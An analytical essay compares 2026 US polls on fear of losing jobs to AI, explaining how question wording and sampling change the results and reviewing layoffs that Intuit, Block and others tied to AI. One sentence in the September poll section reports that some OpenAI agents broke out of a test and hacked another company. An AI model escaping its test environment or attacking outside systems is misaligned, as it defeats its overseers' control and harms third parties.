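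AI use does differ by education. By the same calculation, Democrats, whose share of graduates is 20 points higher, should be about 3 points more likely than Republicans to use AI regularly (0.20 × 16), but in the poll they were 3 points less likely. The party difference in use is within its margin of error, but it suggests that Democrats use AI somewhat less than Republicans with the same education, perhaps because they have a lower opinion of it.

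## How the answer depends on the question

In another survey, which Ipsos began on the same panel three days after the June poll ended, only 6% of employed people said AI would replace their job. Ipsos conducted this labor force survey for the Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group. From June 11 to 16, Ipsos interviewed 1,533 people aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one, and asked the 1,309 who were employed about their own job.

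Opinion is unlikely to have changed much in a week, and the margin of error on the 6% is only about 1.4 points. Most of the difference between 6% and 53% must therefore come from what Ipsos asked and whom it asked.

### The Groundwork survey

The table shows how employed respondents answered the question about their own job.

| Statement | % of employed |
|---|---|
| AI will replace my job | 6 |
| AI is unlikely to replace it, but will improve it by helping with some tasks | 34 |
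| AI won't replace it, but will worsen it by making some tasks harder | 12 |
| AI won't replace it, but will worsen it by making it less fulfilling or satisfying | 12 |
| AI won't affect my job | 34 |
| Skipped | 2 |

In all, 30% expected AI to replace or worsen their job. A similar share of the whole sample, 28%, said AI was having a bad effect on their line of work, while 36% said it was having a good effect and 34% said it was having none. Respondents were much more pessimistic about the country. Asked to choose between two statements about AI in the US economy, 67% said it would make the worker experience worse and 30% said it would improve it. About half (51%) thought business owners and executives would get most or all of the benefit, and 6% thought workers would.

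The 6% probably understates how many workers see a real threat. Ipsos offered "will replace" but not "might replace" or "not sure". The only statement that left some room for doubt, "unlikely to replace", also said AI would improve the job. A worker who saw a 40% chance of being replaced and dreaded it had no statement that fitted. Ipsos did not ask people without work this question, although some may already have lost a job to AI. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 41% of unemployed workers thought AI was having a negative impact on their line of work, against 27% of employed ones. The 41% is a rough figure because only 224 people in the sample were not employed.

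The 67% chose the statement that AI would make things worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers to increase productivity". Ipsos told respondents to pick the better statement even if neither was exactly right, so someone who expected more pressure but no job losses would have chosen it too. That figure is therefore not the share of workers who expect AI to destroy jobs.

### Concern, expectation and the economy at large

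The June household question measured concern, while the Groundwork survey measured expectations, first about people's own jobs and then about the economy. A person can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen, and can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country without being concerned about their own.

Of the other pollsters that asked about concern in the months before the June poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026) came closest to the household question. On May 9–11, it asked 1,549 adult citizens how worried they were about AI replacing jobs "that you and your family depend upon". Of these, 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all. The top two answers add up to 51%, close to the 53% in the June poll, even though YouGov draws its samples from volunteers.

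The two polls differ in their third answer. YouGov offered "slightly worried", which 25% chose, and Ipsos offered "not very concerned", which 22% chose. Ipsos counts its group as not concerned. A headline writer could count YouGov's group as worried and report that three quarters of Americans fear for their family's jobs, based on much the same opinions.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked only about people's own work. Between February 17 and March 20, it asked 1,330 adult citizens how worried they were that they "could lose [their] job or see [their] hours reduced" because of AI. Of the whole sample, 29% were very or somewhat worried, 41% were not, and 30% were not working. Among those who were working, about 41% were worried.

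That 41% is much closer to the 53% than to the 6%. Asking about people's own jobs instead of their household's, and leaving out those without work, seems to lower the figure by about 10 to 15 points. Asking what people expect instead of what they worry about lowers it by about 35 more. These estimates are rough because Annenberg used a different sample, asked in a different season and included reduced hours.

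Annenberg also broke down its answers by AI use. Among workers, 42% of heavy users were worried, as were 39% of light users and 46% of those who had not used AI in the past month. The last group had only about 110 workers, so the differences could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that using AI makes people much more or less afraid for their jobs.

Annenberg's results by party cast some doubt on the explanation that the household question picked up partisan views of the country. Among all adults, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about their own job or hours, the same 14-point gap as on the household question. But in March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found almost no party gap among employed people. If Annenberg is right, Democrats in the June poll may have been more worried than Republicans about their own jobs, and not just about the economy under Trump.

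Questions about the whole economy drew more pessimism. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults on May 13–15 how AI would affect the number of jobs available in the US. Some 65% said it would decrease the number, 18% said it would increase it, and 17% said it would have no impact. The published results have no "not sure" option. In the same week, Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) reported that 68% of 1,000 people agreed, and 11% disagreed, that AI would cause "widespread job losses for American workers" within ten years. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to favor the statement, because some people agree with almost anything a pollster puts to them.

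Annenberg asked a broader question, about AI's impact on "employment and jobs" over the next ten years. Of the 1,320 adults it surveyed from June 16 to July 19, 58% expected a negative impact, 12% a positive one and 23% an equal mix, while 7% were not sure. The 58% is lower than the CBS figure, probably because Annenberg offered a middle answer. Pew Research Center (2026) and Quinnipiac both found that about 70% expected fewer jobs.

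| Survey (2026) | What respondents judged | Who answered | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, June | Concern: AI puts me or someone in my household out of work | Adults | 53 |
| The Economist/YouGov, May | Worry: AI replaces jobs my family and I depend on | Adult citizens | 51 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March | Worry: I lose my job or some hours | Adult citizens with work | 41 |
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June | Expectation: AI will replace my job | Employed people | 6 |
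| CBS News, May | Expectation: fewer US jobs | Adults | 65 |
| Verasight, May | Expectation: widespread job losses in ten years | Adults | 68 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Expectation: negative impact on jobs in ten years | Adults | 58 |
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June | Expectation: worse experience for workers in the economy | Labor force | 67 |

The results for the economy fall within about 10 points despite large differences in wording, while those for people's own jobs and families range from 6% to 53%. Pollsters can therefore measure the public's view of AI and the job market fairly reliably with almost any sensible question, but a figure for personal fear means little unless the reader knows how the question was worded.

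Some of the gap between personal and national answers reflects a general tendency for people to be more optimistic about their own lives than about other people's. In YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), 37% of Americans expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 35% negatively, while for the economy the figures were 17% and 41%. YouGov notes that Americans have shown this tendency on many other topics. *What is Work For?* found that British and American workers also thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves.

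Young adults may be more likely than adults overall to worry about their own families' jobs, but less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the economy. In YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026), 60% of adults under 30 were very or somewhat worried about jobs they and their families relied on, compared with 51% of all adults. In the CBS poll a few days later, 57% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 65% of all adults. Annenberg's summer survey conflicts with the CBS result, with 69% of those under 30 expecting a negative impact on jobs, compared with 50% of people aged 65 and over. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, so its figure for them could be off by almost 9 points, but that is not quite enough to explain the conflict.

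### Headlines that merge the questions

The Daily Caller News Foundation covered the June poll under the headline *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They'll Lose Their Jobs To AI*. The poll measured concern about job loss in the respondent's household, but the headline described it as respondents' fear of losing their own jobs. The story's first sentence described the household correctly.

NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reported the Groundwork survey's two-thirds result for workers in the US economy as if it were about respondents' own jobs. The share who expected AI to make their own job worse was 24%, or 30% including those who expected to be replaced.

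The Center Square's poll is harder to interpret. It found that 70% of registered voters were concerned that AI could replace "their jobs", but its story later described older voters' concern as being about "their jobs or those of others in the community". Among voters aged 65 or over, 72% were concerned. Most of them cannot have been thinking of their own jobs, since 73% of people that age in Annenberg's spring survey were not working. The 70% is therefore more comparable to the 75% who were concerned on the June poll's professions question than to the result of the household question.

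### Why a 5% chance can be a concern

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will take the job, and would need eight months to find another that paid as well. Losing the job would cost $40,000 in pay. At a 5% chance, the average loss is $2,000, but that understates the harm to a family without savings, which could miss mortgage payments or lose its health insurance. People insure their homes against fire although far fewer than one home in 20 burns down. This worker could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned" in the June poll and, a week later, say that AI was unlikely to replace the job.

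Concern about losing a job depends on how bad the loss would be as well as how likely it seems. The severity of the loss may partly explain why YouGov found more worry among people with family incomes under $50,000 (56%) than among those with higher incomes (47%). But poorer workers may also think they are more likely to lose their jobs. In the Groundwork survey, 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners.

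Neither 53% nor 6% is an estimate of how many jobs people think AI will take. In a group of 100 workers, for example, six might put their own chance of being replaced at 80%, 44 at 15%, and 50 at 1%. If people say AI "will" replace them only when they think it more likely than not, 6% will say so. If a 15% chance is enough to cause concern, 50% will be concerned. But the average of their estimates is 0.06 × 80 + 0.44 × 15 + 0.50 × 1, or about 12%, so as a group they expect AI to take about 12 of their 100 jobs. To find that number for real workers, a pollster would have to ask each one for a percentage chance, and the workers could still be wrong.

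Ipsos may have some of the missing evidence. It also asked employed people in the Groundwork survey how likely they were to be laid off within three months, and asked all respondents whether they worried that the jobs they were qualified for would disappear within five to ten years. It held both results for later release. Comparing them with the answers on AI would show how many people worry about losing their work without expecting AI to replace them.

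### From one worker to a household

People will usually report more concern when asked about their household than when asked about a single job, because more jobs are at stake. Suppose 30% of workers fear for their own job, and one partner's fear is independent of the other's. Neither partner would be afraid in 49% of two-worker households (0.7 × 0.7), and at least one would be afraid in the other 51%.

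Partners' fears are linked, however. Partners tend to have similar levels of education, depend on the same local economy and hear each other's bad news from work. Expecting to be replaced also varies with income and race (12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expected it in the Groundwork survey), and people in the same household usually share both. Fears therefore cluster in some households. If the correlation between partners' fears were 0.3, where 0 means no link and 1 means they always match, the share of households with at least one fearful partner would fall from 51% to about 45% (0.51 − 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3). With a perfect correlation it would be 30%, the same as for individuals.

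Households also vary in how many members work. Suppose 20% of adults live in a household where nobody works, 35% where one person does and 45% where two do. With Annenberg's figure of 41% for worry about one's own job, and a correlation of 0.3 between the worries of two workers in the same household, about 40% of adults would be worried workers or live with one. With no correlation, the share would be 44%. The household mix is invented, but both results are far enough below the June poll's 53% to suggest that something else raised that figure.

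A woman who is concerned about her husband's job counts towards the 53% even if he is not concerned at all. General pessimism about AI may also have raised the figure.

### Do questions about concern overstate worry?

It is easy to say "somewhat concerned", and people may say it about a subject they had not thought of until the pollster raised it. An open question avoids this. In May, Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 adults by telephone to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Fewer than 0.5% named advances in computers or technology, and 1% named unemployment or jobs, although they could give more than one answer. More people named the government or poor leadership (26%) and the cost of living or inflation (15%).

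Very few Americans had AI and jobs foremost in mind a month before the June poll. The 53% could still be accurate, because Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, and a person can worry about a job in their household while thinking that prices or the government matter more. The Gallup result is better evidence that the 53% doesn't measure how much time people spend worrying.

Some evidence also suggests that people do not answer such questions carelessly. In the June poll, many respondents were less concerned about their own household than about jobs in some professions. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often they used AI, a factual question. Opinions about AI were therefore nearly as stable as reports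 of using it. However, Annenberg did not repeat its question on job worry, and people may have exaggerated in both surveys.

Answers about worry also correlate with other opinions, which meaningless answers would not. YouGov found that 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their family relied on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 48% of those somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those not worried at all. The larger gap is between the first two groups, which is a reason to pay more attention to the 27% who were very concerned in the June poll than to the 53%. But people who dislike AI in general may say they are very worried about everything to do with it, which would produce the same pattern.

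*What is Work For?*, by Julian Jacobs, tested whether feeling threatened by AI is linked to how people value their job. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the US, Britain, Denmark and India and asked workers how large a guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to quit. Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation in perceived threat (roughly the gap between a typical worker and one who felt clearly more threatened). Jacobs notes that the cause is uncertain, since pessimistic people might both ask for less and expect AI to take their job.

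A pollster who wanted a forecast would do better to ask for a percentage chance. A question about concern has an advantage for finding out who feels insecure, because respondents can consider how much they stand to lose. Two workers may each see a 5% chance of being replaced, but one with a new baby and no savings is likely to report more concern than one with a paid-off house.

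## Whether the fear has grown

Ipsos probably has no earlier figure to compare with the 53%, because it seems to have first asked the household question in 2026. Each question in the Ipsos topline has a code that appears to end with the year Ipsos first asked the question. The codes for the household and professions questions end in Y26, while the code for the question about the increased use of AI ends in Y23. Reuters reported a trend only for that older question.

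### From 68% to 73%

In June 2026, 73% of adults were concerned about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll. Reuters did not give the earlier poll's month or wording. The question is numbered 3145, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll of July 2023 included questions numbered 3140 and 3154. If Ipsos numbers its questions in order, it wrote this one around the middle of 2023. In that case, the 68% is not the result Reuters published in May of that year. *61% of Americans think AI threatens humanity's future* (2023) reported then that more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's negative effects.

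The 2023 respondents were probably volunteers. Ipsos (2023) interviewed 4,414 adults online for the July poll and 4,415 for another in September. Neither topline mentions KnowledgePanel, and both give a "credibility interval" of 1.8 points instead of a margin of error. Ipsos uses credibility intervals when it has not picked respondents at random. By January 2024, Ipsos (2024) was using KnowledgePanel for a Reuters poll, though that poll's topline misprints the year of the interviews as 2023.

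If the 68% came from a poll as large as those two, chance could account for a difference of about 2.3 points (√(1.8² + 1.5²)). That would not explain a rise of five points, but the change of sample might. KnowledgePanel's average error is a little over 2 points, and Pew Research Center has found volunteer samples about half as accurate as probability panels. An error of 4 or 5 points in the 2023 figure would therefore not be unusual, and could account for the whole rise.

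The switch probably made the rise look larger than it was. People who volunteer for online surveys are likely to be more comfortable with technology than the average adult, while KnowledgePanel includes people who had no internet access until Ipsos gave them a tablet. Skipped answers have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. The 2023 toplines do not list any, but 2% of respondents skipped the question in June 2026, and leaving them out would raise the 73% by about a point.

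The question is about AI in general, so even a real five-point rise would not show that more people feared for their jobs.

### Why 71% did not fall to 53%

In August 2025, 71% of Americans told Ipsos they were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to Reuters (2025). Ten months later, 53% were concerned about their own household. Ipsos (2025) also used KnowledgePanel for the August poll, interviewing 4,446 adults from August 13 to 18, so the sample does not explain the difference.

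The August question was about workers in general, not the respondent's household. Within the June poll, concern about jobs in some professions was 22 points higher than concern about the household, so the 18-point gap between August and June is not evidence that the fear has declined.

The August question set a higher bar than the June one, so the 71% in August and the 75% who were concerned in June that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions do not establish a four-point rise. Someone who expects AI to replace most translators, but expects the translators to find other work, could be concerned about "some professions" without being concerned about "too many people" losing work "permanently". HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows* left out "permanently" when it reported the August result, which makes the two questions look more alike than they are.

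The answer options seem to have differed as well. HCAMag reported that 28% were not concerned in August, which leaves about 1% who were unsure or skipped the question. In June, about 9% gave no opinion on the professions question. Among people who did give an opinion, 72% were concerned in August and 82% in June, so leaving out the others widens the apparent rise from four points to ten.

The questions about electricity have the same problem. In August 2025, 61% were concerned about the amount of power AI needs, and in June 2026, 77% were concerned that it could make electricity more expensive. Only the second question mentions a cost to the respondent.

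### Surveys that repeated their questions

Three other pollsters have repeated their own questions about AI or technology. Gallup asks workers whether they worry that technology could make their job obsolete, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) gives the latest result. Gallup and Bentley University also ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good (Gallup, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) has published its March 2026 results on AI alongside its earlier ones. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited, and since 2024 how AI will affect the number of jobs.

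| Question | Who answered | Earlier results (%) | Latest result (%) | Change since the previous result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: worried technology could make my job obsolete | Workers | 20 (2025) | 27 (2026) | +7 |
| Quinnipiac: concerned AI may make my job obsolete | Employed adults | 24 (May 2023), 21 (April 2025) | 30 (March 2026) | +9 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce job opportunities | Adults | 56 (April 2025) | 70 (March 2026) | +14 |
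| Pew: AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Adults | 64 (August 2024) | 71 (June 2026) | +7 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | Adults | 40 (2023), 31 (2025) | 39 (2026) | +8 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | Adults | 52 (2023), 51 (2024), 50 (2025) | 52 (June 2026) | +2 |

All four questions about jobs show a clear rise. The two general questions about AI are no higher than they were in 2023.

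### Workers' fears for their own jobs

The Gallup and Quinnipiac questions about workers' own jobs come closest to the household question. Gallup published its 27% figure on September 15, 2026. It asked about technology, which also includes warehouse robots and self-checkout machines. If Gallup interviewed 500 workers each year, the margin of error for the change would be about 5 points before adjusting for weighting. A 7-point rise would probably be real, but two surveys of that size could not firmly establish it.

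Quinnipiac's results strengthen the evidence that the fear has grown. Its interviewers phoned randomly generated numbers and asked specifically about AI. The table shows the percentage of employed people who gave each answer and the date Quinnipiac published each poll.

| Poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not so concerned | Not concerned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8 | 16 | 22 | 55 |
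| April 2025 | 6 | 15 | 22 | 56 |
| March 2026 | 10 | 20 | 21 | 48 |

Quinnipiac University described worry about AI taking one's own job as essentially unchanged between May 2023 and April 2025, although ChatGPT and its rivals spread widely in that time. Worry then rose by nine points in less than a year. The share who were not concerned at all fell by eight points, while the share who were "not so concerned" hardly changed. Some workers may have gone straight from not concerned at all to concerned, or many may have moved one step up the scale. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so its results cannot show which.

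Quinnipiac's published margins of error for the two latest polls are not comparable. They are 3.3 points for the 867 employed people in April 2025 and 4.3 points for the 800 in March 2026. The second figure includes the design effect, and the first does not appear to. The margin for a simple random sample of 800 is about 3.5 points, so the design effect in 2026 was about 1.5, or (4.3 / 3.5)². If the 2025 poll had the same design effect, its margin was about 4.1 points.

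These margins are for a result of 50%, and they are smaller for results of 21% and 30%. The margin for the change between the two polls is therefore about 5 points, which puts the true rise between 4 and 14 points. The rise since May 2023 is only 6 points, which is just outside the margin if that poll surveyed a similar number of workers.

Two pollsters using different questions and samples both found that more workers feared for their own jobs in 2026 than in 2025. The fear rose as employers linked more layoffs to AI, but neither series shows what caused the increase. About seven in ten workers in each 2026 survey were still not worried.

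### Expectations for the number of jobs

Pessimism about the job market rose as well. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 2026, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% of 1,562 adults polled from April 3 to 7, 2025. The margin of error for this 14-point rise is about 4 points, including the design effect in both polls. Over the same period, the share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%, the share expecting little difference fell from 24% to 18%, and the share with no opinion fell from 7% to 5%.

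Pew found a smaller rise over a longer period, with the share expecting fewer jobs going from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Its latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of 1.8 points. Even if the 2024 survey had twice that margin, the margin for the change would be 4 points, so the 7-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. Over the same period, the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10% and the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%.

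Joining the Pew and Quinnipiac series would create a false trend because their questions differed. Pew asked about the next 20 years and offered "not sure" as an answer, while Quinnipiac set no time limit. Placing Pew's 64% in 2024 before Quinnipiac's 56% in 2025 would therefore wrongly suggest that pessimism fell. The difference in time frame may also explain why Quinnipiac found the larger rise. Many people already believed in 2024 that AI would eventually eliminate jobs, and some of them may since have come to expect it soon, a change Pew's question would not measure.

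The share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% between the two Pew Research Center surveys, the largest increase of any age group. It rose from 66% to 74% among those aged 30 to 49, from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64, and from 58% to 63% among those aged 65 or over. In 2024, adults under 30 were less likely than those aged 30 to 64 to expect fewer jobs, but by 2026 they were just as likely to.

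CBS News found in May 2026 that adults under 30 were less pessimistic than others about the number of jobs, whereas Annenberg found that they were more pessimistic about AI's impact on jobs. Quinnipiac's March poll agrees with Annenberg: 81% of adults born in 1997 or later expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of those born before 1946. Pew's figures fall between the CBS and Annenberg results but don't show young adults to be less worried than average, so the CBS result now looks like the exception.

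### Concern about AI in general

Pew's question about concern and excitement has the longest record. The figures are percentages of all adults.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
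| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the first months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Both surveys were large, with 11,004 respondents in Pew Research Center (2023) and 11,201 in the later one, so the 14-point jump was not chance. The later survey's topline (Pew Research Center, 2023) also shows that the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%. Since then, the share answering "more concerned" has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently and began doing some interviews by phone after June 2024, but neither change could easily have obscured a large trend.

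Pew's flat results cast more doubt on the five-point rise Reuters reported. Pew and Ipsos both asked about the increased use of AI, and Pew drew its respondents from a probability panel throughout. If concern had grown much since the summer of 2023, Pew should have found some sign of it.

Pew's question can miss some kinds of change, however, because Pew asks which feeling is stronger but not how strong it is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now frightened of losing a job gives the same answer in both years. Concern could therefore have deepened among the half of Americans who were already more concerned than excited without changing Pew's figures.

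How much opinion appears to have changed depends on the starting year. In Gallup's polling, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level. Quinnipiac's question about workers' own jobs also had its lowest result in 2025, although the dip was small enough to be chance. Any survey that began in 2025 may therefore make the growth in worry look new when part of it is a return to earlier levels.

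That caution applies to another Quinnipiac question. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and Quinnipiac has no 2023 figure for comparison. Only four points of that rise match a fall in the share who expected more good than harm, from 38% to 34%. The other seven match a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%, as people made up their minds about AI.

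### The September 2026 poll

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026 found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that this was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. Only 11% thought the impact was positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer, according to Reuters.

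The three-point rise since August to a "new high" could be chance. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change between them is about 4 points. The series also began in March, so it has no figure from a year earlier for comparison.

The question was not specifically about jobs either, and much of the AI news that month concerned safety. Reuters noted that OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents broke out of a test that summer and hacked a second company, and that a researcher had left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Respondents thought, by 73% to 23%, that it was more important for the US to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of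 other countries. These answers show that the public was worried about AI in September, but Reuters did not report a new result for the household question.

### What the household question might have found a year earlier

The rise in workers' fears for their own jobs gives a rough guess of how people would have answered the household question in spring 2025. The guess uses the same invented household mix and 0.3 correlation between partners' worries as the estimate based on Annenberg's figure for workers. If 21% of workers fear for their own jobs, as Quinnipiac found in April 2025, about 22% of adults are worried workers or live with one. If 30% of workers do, as in March 2026, the share of adults is about 31%.

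That is a rise of about nine points, so the figure for the household question might have been 44% in April 2025 instead of 53%. It could have been lower, because people may also answer with the whole economy in mind, and pessimism about jobs in the economy rose 14 points in Quinnipiac's polls. It could have been higher if many answers mainly reflect general unease about AI, which Pew found almost unchanged.

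## Job cuts that companies linked to AI before the poll

Workers' fears for their own jobs rose between spring 2025 and spring 2026. From October 2025, several large American employers announced job cuts that they or reporters linked to AI. In its story on the June poll, Reuters called these a "wave of AI-related job cuts" and named one company, the software firm Intuit, though Intuit's chief executive had told analysts that AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

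### Intuit

On May 20, 2026, two weeks before the poll began, Intuit announced that it would cut its full-time workforce by 17%. The company makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks. Fortune (2026) reported that Intuit planned to lay off about 3,000 of its roughly 18,200 employees worldwide and close offices in Nevada and California.

Intuit's chief executive, Goodarzi (2026), explained the decision in a memo to staff, *Architecting Intuit for a new chapter of growth*. He wrote that the company had too many layers of management and too many jobs that consisted of coordinating other people. He wanted teams to work together in fewer places. Intuit had also nearly finished combining TurboTax with its personal finance service, Credit Karma, which left some people with overlapping roles. It was spending less on some parts of the business, including the marketing service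 Mailchimp, to concentrate on three "Big Bets".

In the memo, Goodarzi brought up AI in the first of those bets, which was to expand Intuit's "AI-native platform" for customers. The other two were to handle more of customers' money and to win more mid-sized businesses. He did not write that AI would take over the work of the people who were leaving.

When analysts asked him about this on a conference call the same day, he answered, "None of it had to do with AI," according to SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026). He also denied that Intuit planned to automate the laid-off employees' tasks. CFO Dive (2026) reported that the finance chief, Sandeep Aujla, said most of the savings would go to profit. As Reuters reported, Intuit wanted to focus on bets that included AI, but only a small part of the savings was going to those bets.

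The denial leaves some doubt about AI's role. Goodarzi told analysts that Intuit's growth areas needed little of the money "because of the productivity we see internally", and SiliconANGLE reported that Intuit needed fewer project managers and business operations staff because its teams could now work faster. AI tools are an obvious possible source of such gains at a software company, but neither statement shows that they were the cause.

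Intuit was in good financial health. Its revenue for the quarter rose 10% from a year earlier to $8.6 billion, and its operating income rose 8% to $4.0 billion. It raised its revenue forecast for the year and spent $1.6 billion in the quarter buying back its shares, according to Intuit (2026). The layoffs would cost $300 million to $340 million, mostly in the following quarter.

Intuit lowered its forecast for TurboTax, and its shares had their worst fall in more than two decades, according to Bloomberg's *Intuit Suffers Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Job Cuts* (2026). The Investing.com story *Intuit slumps to more than five-year low on slashed TurboTax outlook* (2026) reported that the shares had lost about 51% since January and linked the decline to fears about AI tools. If customers began using a chatbot for their taxes, AI could lead to job losses at Intuit without doing any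 employee's work. Goodarzi rejected that idea too, arguing that people pay for confidence that their taxes are right.

Two years earlier, Intuit had explained a smaller cut in almost the opposite way. Estrada (2024) reported in *Intuit is laying off 1,800 employees* that the company laid off about 1,800 people, 10% of its staff, in July 2024 as part of a strategic shift towards AI, and that its leaders said the aim was not to save money. In 2026, the savings were going to profit and executives said AI was not the reason. Fortune nevertheless wrote that the 2024 cut "was also framed around an AI reset", implying that Intuit had framed both cuts that way.

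### The other large cuts

People called job cuts "AI-related" for several reasons. A company could mean that AI now did the work, that it needed the money for AI, or that it was reorganizing because of AI or around AI products. Sometimes only reporters linked the cuts to AI.

| Company | Announced | Jobs | Share of staff | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | October 28, 2025 | 14,000 | 4% of corporate staff | Company: AI calls for a leaner organization |
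| Amazon | January 28, 2026 | 16,000 | About 5% of corporate staff | Reporters |
| Block | February 26, 2026 | Over 4,000 | Over 40% | Company: smaller teams with AI can do the work |
| Meta | April 23, 2026 | About 8,000 | 10% | Company: the savings help pay for AI |
| Microsoft | April 23, 2026 | Buyout offers to about 8,750 people | 7% of US staff | Reporters |
| Intuit | May 20, 2026 | About 3,000 | 17% | Company: more focus on AI products, among other aims; executives denied that AI was the reason |

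Amazon and Block made their announcements before Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. Meta, Microsoft and Intuit made theirs afterward, so those announcements cannot help explain the rise in workers' fears that Quinnipiac found, but they were recent news when Ipsos ran the June poll.

### Block and the claim that AI does the work

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it was laying off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees, Kurtenbach (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a "significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more", according to Payments Dive.

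If Dorsey is right, people who do similar work at other companies have reason to worry, because their employers can get similar tools. Block has made its own AI agent, Goose, freely available. Dorsey expected most companies to make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Meta and Intuit both made large cuts in the next three months, but their chief executives denied that AI was doing the work.

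In an interview with Estrada (2026) for *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, Block's finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, supported the claim by saying that staff had used AI tools to build a model for judging lending risk in a fraction of the three months it used to take. She also cited a 40% increase per engineer since September, though it is unclear whether she meant the code they produced or their use of AI tools.

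Ahuja told people who thought Block was using AI as an excuse for overhiring to "look at the data." Block's gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026.

The 2026 figure is almost useless as evidence about AI, because layoffs automatically raise profit per employee. Block expected its gross profit to grow by 18% while its staff fell from about 10,000 to about 6,000. Gross profit per employee would be about 1.97 times the 2025 level (1.18 / 0.6). Without the layoffs, it would have risen by only 18%.

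The earlier growth is better evidence, but it has other possible causes. A drop from 13,000 employees to 10,000 would have raised the figure from $500,000 to $650,000 with no change in profit. Block had also expanded into lending and "buy now, pay later" services, which can raise profit without many more staff. By March 2026, Block had used Goose internally for only about 18 months, so the tool can hardly explain much of the rise to $750,000 in 2024.

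Dorsey admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, but said it had corrected the problem in 2024 and that over-hiring was not the whole explanation. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a much smaller round of layoffs less than three weeks before Block announced the larger cut. AI tools cannot have improved enough in those three weeks to raise the share of unneeded staff from 10% to 40%. More likely, Block had already been planning the larger cut, which fits Ahuja's description of it as part of a "two-year journey".

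Block used blander language in its securities filing on the day of the announcement, *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), where it said the purpose was to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". Block mentioned AI tools only among the risks, warning that they might not bring the expected benefits. It attached Dorsey's letter in a way that exempted the letter from one form of legal liability. Companies often do this with letters about their results, so it doesn't suggest that Dorsey's explanation was insincere.

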